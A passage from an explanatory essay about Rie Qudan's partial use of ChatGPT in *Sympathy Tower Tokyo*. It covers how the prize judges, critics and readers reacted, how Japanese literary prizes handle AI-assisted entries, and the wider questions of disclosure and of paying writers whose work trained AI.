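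Novelists are a small share of the people she worries about. Thorbecke cites a study by OpenAI's economic research team and a Harvard economist of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from between May 2024 and June 2025. More than 28% of queries involved help with writing, but only 1.4% of those were for fiction. Most of the rest were for everyday text such as emails, where people have less reason to care about the process and want to finish quickly.

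In *Between Creativity and Control*, Oberwinkler argues from the novel that Qudan is fundamentally sceptical of AI-generated writing, even though she uses AI herself. Qudan's comments about "Shadow Rain" are consistent with that reading. She doubts that AI can write anything she would want to have written, but she has been consistently positive about it as something to talk to while she writes. In the NHK interview, she said that her greatest expectations were for how humans use the technology, not for the technology itself.

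### The "AI novelist"

Qudan travelled to Vietnam in November 2025 for the publication of the novel's Vietnamese translation. In her essay about the trip, *Rising early, moving quickly*, she recalls a three-hour debate at Hanoi University of Culture with writers, students and a prominent AI researcher. She was struck by the optimism about AI, both on television and in the lecture halls. One participant told her proudly that the country was promoting AI as a national project. She reports this with interest and takes no position on what governments should do about AI.

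Qudan writes that AI, which people often contrast with physically embodied human beings, "has transported my body to distant places" by giving her and her audiences something to discuss. The label "AI novelist" made her uncomfortable at first, but she now feels "something close to affection" for it. Her discomfort was understandable, since the label ties her name to the small part of the novel that she says she did not write. She has decided that any label she is given will be the product of her own stories and words, and that this is something to be proud of.

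The same essay adds to her account of the novel's origins. When someone in Hanoi asked why she had wanted to write about a prison, she remembered visiting Hoa Lo, a former colonial prison in the city, about ten years earlier and seeing life-sized mannequins chained up in its cells. She was startled to realise that the visit might have shaped the book. A chat log would not have recorded such an influence, and even the complete log of "Shadow Rain" does not show the experiences behind what she typed.

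When an aspiring writer at the last event said they never seemed to finish anything, Qudan replied that a pile of half-written novels "is not, in itself, a waste of time". She spent most of two free days in Ho Chi Minh City writing a newspaper column in her hotel room, and wished those days could go on. A chatbot could have finished the column in a minute, but she would have missed out on writing it, which was the part of the trip she was enjoying.

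Her Japanese publisher, Shinchosha, issued the novel in paperback on 22 April 2026 with new bonus material. Washinmura's *Akutagawa Prize-Winning Novel 'Tokyo Sympathy Tower' (Rie Qudan) to be Released* describes the book as much discussed for its generative AI themes. In June Shinchosha launched a subscription service, Shincho QUE, with a conversation between Qudan and the AI researcher Satoshi Kurahara. According to PR Times' *【New Subscription 'Shincho QUE'】Why Is AI-Generated Creation Taboo?*, they discussed why people so often stigmatize creative work made with AI.

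## How judges, critics and other writers responded

The judges of the Akutagawa Prize praised *Sympathy Tower Tokyo* as almost flawless, and English-language news reports repeated the praise in January 2024. The judges had chosen the book before the press conference where Qudan made the 5% remark, so nothing she said there could have influenced them.

### What the judges knew

Shuichi Yoshida, a novelist on the panel, gave the most direct account of how it dealt with AI. In *Japan author sparks debate after revealing she used AI in book*, a Kyodo report carried by the South China Morning Post, he says that AI hardly came up in the discussions and that "it may have been perceived as just another character in the story". Yoshida was guessing at what his colleagues thought, but AI Business reported as fact that the panel saw AI as a character.

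The judges knew that the novel contained a chatbot, since AI-built answers the heroine's questions in the text. They apparently did not discuss where its answers came from. One of them might have heard privately that Qudan used ChatGPT, but judging by Yoshida's account, the panel is unlikely to have considered it. They probably assumed that Qudan had made up AI-built's lines, as they would with any character.

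The judges do not always award the prize. In 2025 they gave no award because they found no candidate worthy, as the Italian magazine L'Indiependente points out in its review of the novel. Qudan kept her prize, as Yu records in *Award-Winning AI Literature*, a list of prizewinning works involving AI.

### The dispute in Japan and abroad

Kyodo found people on social media arguing both for and against Qudan. Book contest organizers questioned how AI was affecting authors' creativity, though most thought it was far from producing a superior novel on its own. AI Business relays a veteran editor's comment to Kyodo that publishers would like to know about AI use in advance, much as they expect citations. The editor admitted that AI use is hard to detect and warned that "some readers may feel cheated if they find out after the fact".

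The critic Akira Okawada told Kyodo that many authors already used AI to find themes or plan a structure. If so, Qudan was unusual mainly because she talked about it. Okawada still wanted writers to discuss whether AI would eventually replace their creativity.

The English translation appeared only in 2025, so most people outside Japan were arguing about a book they could not read and knew from headlines about ChatGPT. L'Indiependente calls it misleading to present *Sympathy Tower Tokyo* as the novel written by ChatGPT. It argues that Qudan wrote the book with ChatGPT, and that the bot is a real character in the novel, playing itself.

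### What Japanese prizes allow

The Hoshi Shinichi Award had rules for AI-assisted entries before Qudan's win, although AI Business presented it as a prize that was already changing its rules in response to cases like hers. The newspaper company Nikkei launched the award in 2013 for very short science fiction, in honour of the writer Shinichi Hoshi, and accepted work by non-humans from the start. It still did so in 2025, provided that the entrant had a guardian or agent whom the organisers could contact. According to the organisers' closing notice, a past winner, Kamome Ashizawa, devised the rules for AI-assisted entries for the 11th round, in 2023.

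Those rules were for a prize that welcomed AI, but they banned verbatim AI text and required entrants to keep records of their process. Qudan says she left one of ChatGPT's sentences unchanged, so her novel would have broken the ban on verbatim text.

Nikkei's results for the 13th round, published in February 2026, counted 491 of 2,107 entries (about 23%) as partly AI-written, up from 93 of 1,657 (about 6%) a year earlier. Three of the four winners in the general division had used AI, but in very different amounts. Yu reports that the grand prize winner, Shamizui, apparently used it only to name a fictional disease. Rino Takinouchi started from material ChatGPT had produced, corrected its confused pronouns and broken logic, and changed the ending.

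The science fiction writer Motoko Arai, who judged the award's first round and returned for the 14th, recalls in Nikkei's *第14回 日経「星新一賞」* (2026) that AI writing a novel was a pipe dream at the time of the first. The 14th round drew 2,725 entries and will be the last. The organisers announced on 30 November 2026 that the award had fulfilled its original purpose to a certain extent. Nozomi Ohmori, who used to help select the finalists, suspects that the growth in AI entries was one reason for ending it, according to TechnoEdge's *日経「星新一賞」が第14回で終了へ、AI作品も受け付けた理系文学賞に幕* (2026). The organisers have not confirmed this.

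Other Japanese prizes differ widely:

- **AlphaPolis Fantasy Novel Awards:** The publisher AlphaPolis now bans AI-generated works. It changed its guidelines after a mostly AI-written novel won its grand prize and readers' prize, and cancelled the planned book and manga, according to Automaton's *AI-generated isekai novel that won a literary contest Grand Prize*.
- **Moon Life Contest:** The contest's 2026 rules make adult entrants responsible for any AI they use and ask them to keep records. The organisers may disqualify anyone who cannot produce these or explain them adequately.
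- **AI Noberisuto Literary Prize:** This prize was founded in 2022 for stories and poems written with the software of that name, according to *When AI Magic Meets Creative Writing* (2026).
- **Chozen Literary Award:** Kanazawa University's prize for young writers had no rule on AI through its eighth round. One of its judges, the novelist Ran Satomi, wrote in October 2025 that very few prizes expressly allowed AI and that using it elsewhere was a grey area. Satomi knew that judges could not catch every cheat and decided to trust the entrants.

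In *AI가 쓴 소설 쏟아져"⋯日 신인문학상 '존폐 위기'*, Kim (김, 2026) relays a Nikkei report that the Hayakawa SF Contest received 1,012 entries in 2026, up from the usual 400 or so. Someone at the publisher estimated that at least two or three in ten involved generative AI, but could not confirm it. In one suspected case, the writing suddenly became smoother halfway through the manuscript and the blank lines between paragraphs disappeared. Entries for Shinchosha's newcomer prize rose by 30%. Paying people to read the extra manuscripts can cost a prize millions of yen a year, and some in the industry expect prizes to close.

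### Whether she earned the prize

Some of Qudan's critics think that a writing prize should go only to someone who wrote the whole book. AI Business describes a Chinese case that shows why this matters. In 2023 Shen Yang, a journalism professor at Tsinghua University, used 66 prompts to generate *The Land of Machine Memories*, then cut it from 43,000 words to about 6,000 for a science fiction competition. An organiser knew how the story had been made but, as an experiment, didn't tell the judges. Three of the six voted for it, enough for a second prize, which gave entrants who had written their own stories good reason to feel aggrieved.

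Qudan's case differs from Shen's in how the AI text was used, as well as in how much there was. Shen submitted AI prose as the story itself, under a pen name that the AI had also made up. Qudan says AI prose appears in her novel only where a chatbot is speaking. Novelists have long put real advertisements and newspaper cuttings into their books, and readers do not usually think less of them for it. Readers who learn that some of AI-built's lines came from ChatGPT find out that the novel's portrayal of a chatbot is more realistic than it seemed. But if Sara's memories of her rape had come from ChatGPT, they would have to reconsider what Qudan had done as a novelist.

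This defence relies on her word that she used no AI text elsewhere. It also leaves a small part of the objection unanswered, because a judge who admired how well she imitated a chatbot's tone may have been praising something she had partly copied. But the judges were assessing a whole novel, and a page of chatbot dialogue is unlikely to have decided the prize.

### Whether she should have told the judges

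The judges might have wanted to know about the AI text, even if it is legitimate as a chatbot's speech. A reader can see that AI-built is a chatbot and still assume that Qudan invented what it says. The Russian writer Yana Vagner made her use of AI clear in "30–70", which won the Valentin Kataev Literary Prize in 2025. According to Yu, the story opens with Vagner's prompt and the reply from Alice, Yandex's AI assistant, and later uses Alice for a series of climate reports. Qudan's judges would have known that her novel contained AI text if *Shincho* had printed a short note with it.

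In her defence, Qudan had no obvious opportunity to tell the judges. Authors do not apply for the Akutagawa Prize, which considers work already published in magazines, so she had no entry form to fill in. She also spoke about ChatGPT on the night she won, when she could have kept quiet with little risk of anyone finding out. She then faced questions about it for more than a year, which gives future winners who use AI a reason not to disclose it.

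Two disputes outside Japan show how much harder such cases are when the author denies using AI. INODS UNVEIL's *書評誌は、いかにして「AI生成の小説」に向き合うのか* describes the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize, whose rules did not mention AI. Researchers using the detection software Pangram judged Jamir Nazir's winning regional entry to be entirely AI-generated. The foundation behind the prize checked drafts, interviewed the winners, concluded that none had used AI to write their stories and gave Nazir the overall prize. That year the jury of the Prix Goncourt, France's most prestigious literary prize, dropped a novel by Thélyson Orélien, citing several AI analyses that agreed with one another and plagiarism in his earlier columns. Orélien denied that a machine had written any of his sentences.

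Qudan told everyone herself that she had used ChatGPT, so the judges did not have to rely on detection software. The editor's request for advance notice would make a sensible rule, but it is harsh to blame her for not following it, since no such rule existed.

### Consent and payment

The complaint about how developers made ChatGPT would have remained even if Qudan had told the judges she used it. In her Bloomberg column, Thorbecke calls writers "understandably furious" that companies trained AI on millions of their books without permission or pay. Japanese law offers them little help. *AIの使用について* (2023), a statement by the Japanese science fiction label Kaguya, explains that developers may generally use copyrighted works for data analysis without permission, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the ideas or feelings expressed in them. Kaguya adds that this does not settle the ethical question,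 and hopes everyone who works on fiction will receive fair pay and credit.

The complaint is mainly against the developers, and it also applies to anyone who uses ChatGPT to draft an email. Taking the prize away from Qudan would not pay any author. She also has a better reason than most users to reproduce the software's words, because she wants readers to examine how a chatbot talks and they need to see its language to do that. But that reason applies only to AI-built's speeches. Qudan also used ChatGPT for advice and encouragement, and the book it helped her write won her a prize and an international readership, while the authors whose work trained it got nothing. She knew of the grievance, because her character Sara accuses AI-built of stealing other people's words.

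### Thorbecke's defence of Qudan

Thorbecke argues that the outrage reflects less on Qudan's writing than on how unprepared the literary world is for a technology already in use. She cites an informal online survey of 1,200 authors, 45% of whom said generative AI helped them with their work, and describes Qudan as merely one of the first to admit it. She wants writers to use AI as "a deliberate tool rather than a ghostwriter". She thinks Qudan's critics missed the irony that turning AI's emptiness into art is the most human thing a writer can do now.

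This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Qudan did not earn the prize, because it explains the purpose of the chatbot's prose. It is less helpful on whether writers should disclose their use of AI. If nearly half of authors use AI and few admit it, judges have more reason to ask, though an informal survey is weak evidence of how many authors use it.

Thorbecke agrees with the writers about payment and treats compensation and creativity as separate matters. They are separate, so her defence of the novel's creativity does not affect the writers' claim for compensation. She also writes that Qudan was "stealing words right back" from the machines, but the machines were trained on other writers' work, and those writers got nothing back from Qudan's borrowing.

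Thorbecke wrote in September 2025 that machines still struggled with "voice, intimacy and soul". A defence that relies on AI prose being empty will become harder to make as the prose improves.

### Yoichi Ochiai and Satoshi Ogawa

The media artist and researcher Yoichi Ochiai tried to give AI prose a voice in his first novel, *Subete wa keisan de dekite iru* ("Everything Is Made of Computation"), which came out on 18 September 2026. It follows a 29-year-old systems engineer's conversations with an AI. Ochiai told Real Sound's *1文字も書いていない？* (2026) that he had not written a single character of the text.

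Early drafts had flat narration and little that was new. From February to July he further trained a language model on about 350 million characters of his own words, which he compares to some 4,000 paperbacks. Published books alone would have produced only parody, he said, and his 250 or so academic papers added no personality. The writing improved once he included private messages and transcripts of his speech. He had a rule never to edit the text himself or tell the AI directly what to fix.

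Qudan and Ochiai both noticed how bland a chatbot's prose can be. Qudan used that prose for a character who is supposed to sound bland, while Ochiai spent months getting rid of the blandness. He has been open about the AI's role, but the problem of consent remains because the model had already learned from other people's writing before it was trained on his.

Satoshi Ogawa won the Naoki Prize, the Akutagawa's counterpart for popular fiction, in January 2023. In *What Can Humans Still Do in the Age of AI?* (Ogawa, 2026), he expects AI to surpass human writers in some well-defined genres and is not very worried. He points out that people buy rice to eat it, but when they buy a painting they are paying for more than pigment. Someone looking at a Van Gogh also thinks of the artist's struggles and his severed ear. Ogawa argues that AI can produce a work but not the human story around it.

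His argument helps explain why a page of chatbot dialogue caused so much controversy. If readers care about how a person came to write a book, learning that software wrote even a little of it changes the book for them. Ochiai's novel complicates this because a machine wrote every sentence, but there is still a human story behind it, involving his old diaries and months of failed versions.

### Readers of the translation

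Some readers of the English edition still judge the novel by Qudan's use of AI. Nicky, who gave it one star in December 2026, objects to any AI text, whatever the percentage: "When I pick up a book, I want to read a human's words." For such a reader, it makes no difference that the novel gives the AI text to a chatbot, and only a warning before buying the book would have helped. Nicky also doubts, from the style, that AI's share was as low as 5%, but admits that this is difficult to judge in a translation. It can't be judged from the English style, because Kirkwood chose the English words.

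Rebecca Foster's review, *#NovNov26 Buddy Read* (Bookish Beck, 2026), is lukewarm for other reasons. She finds Sara's conversations with AI-built playful but "ultimately fatuous", the mixture of formats scattered and the characters underexplored, though she praises Kirkwood's deft handling of the humour and wordplay. Nicky also thought that the novel "never quite hung together", a criticism that doesn't depend on Qudan's use of ChatGPT.
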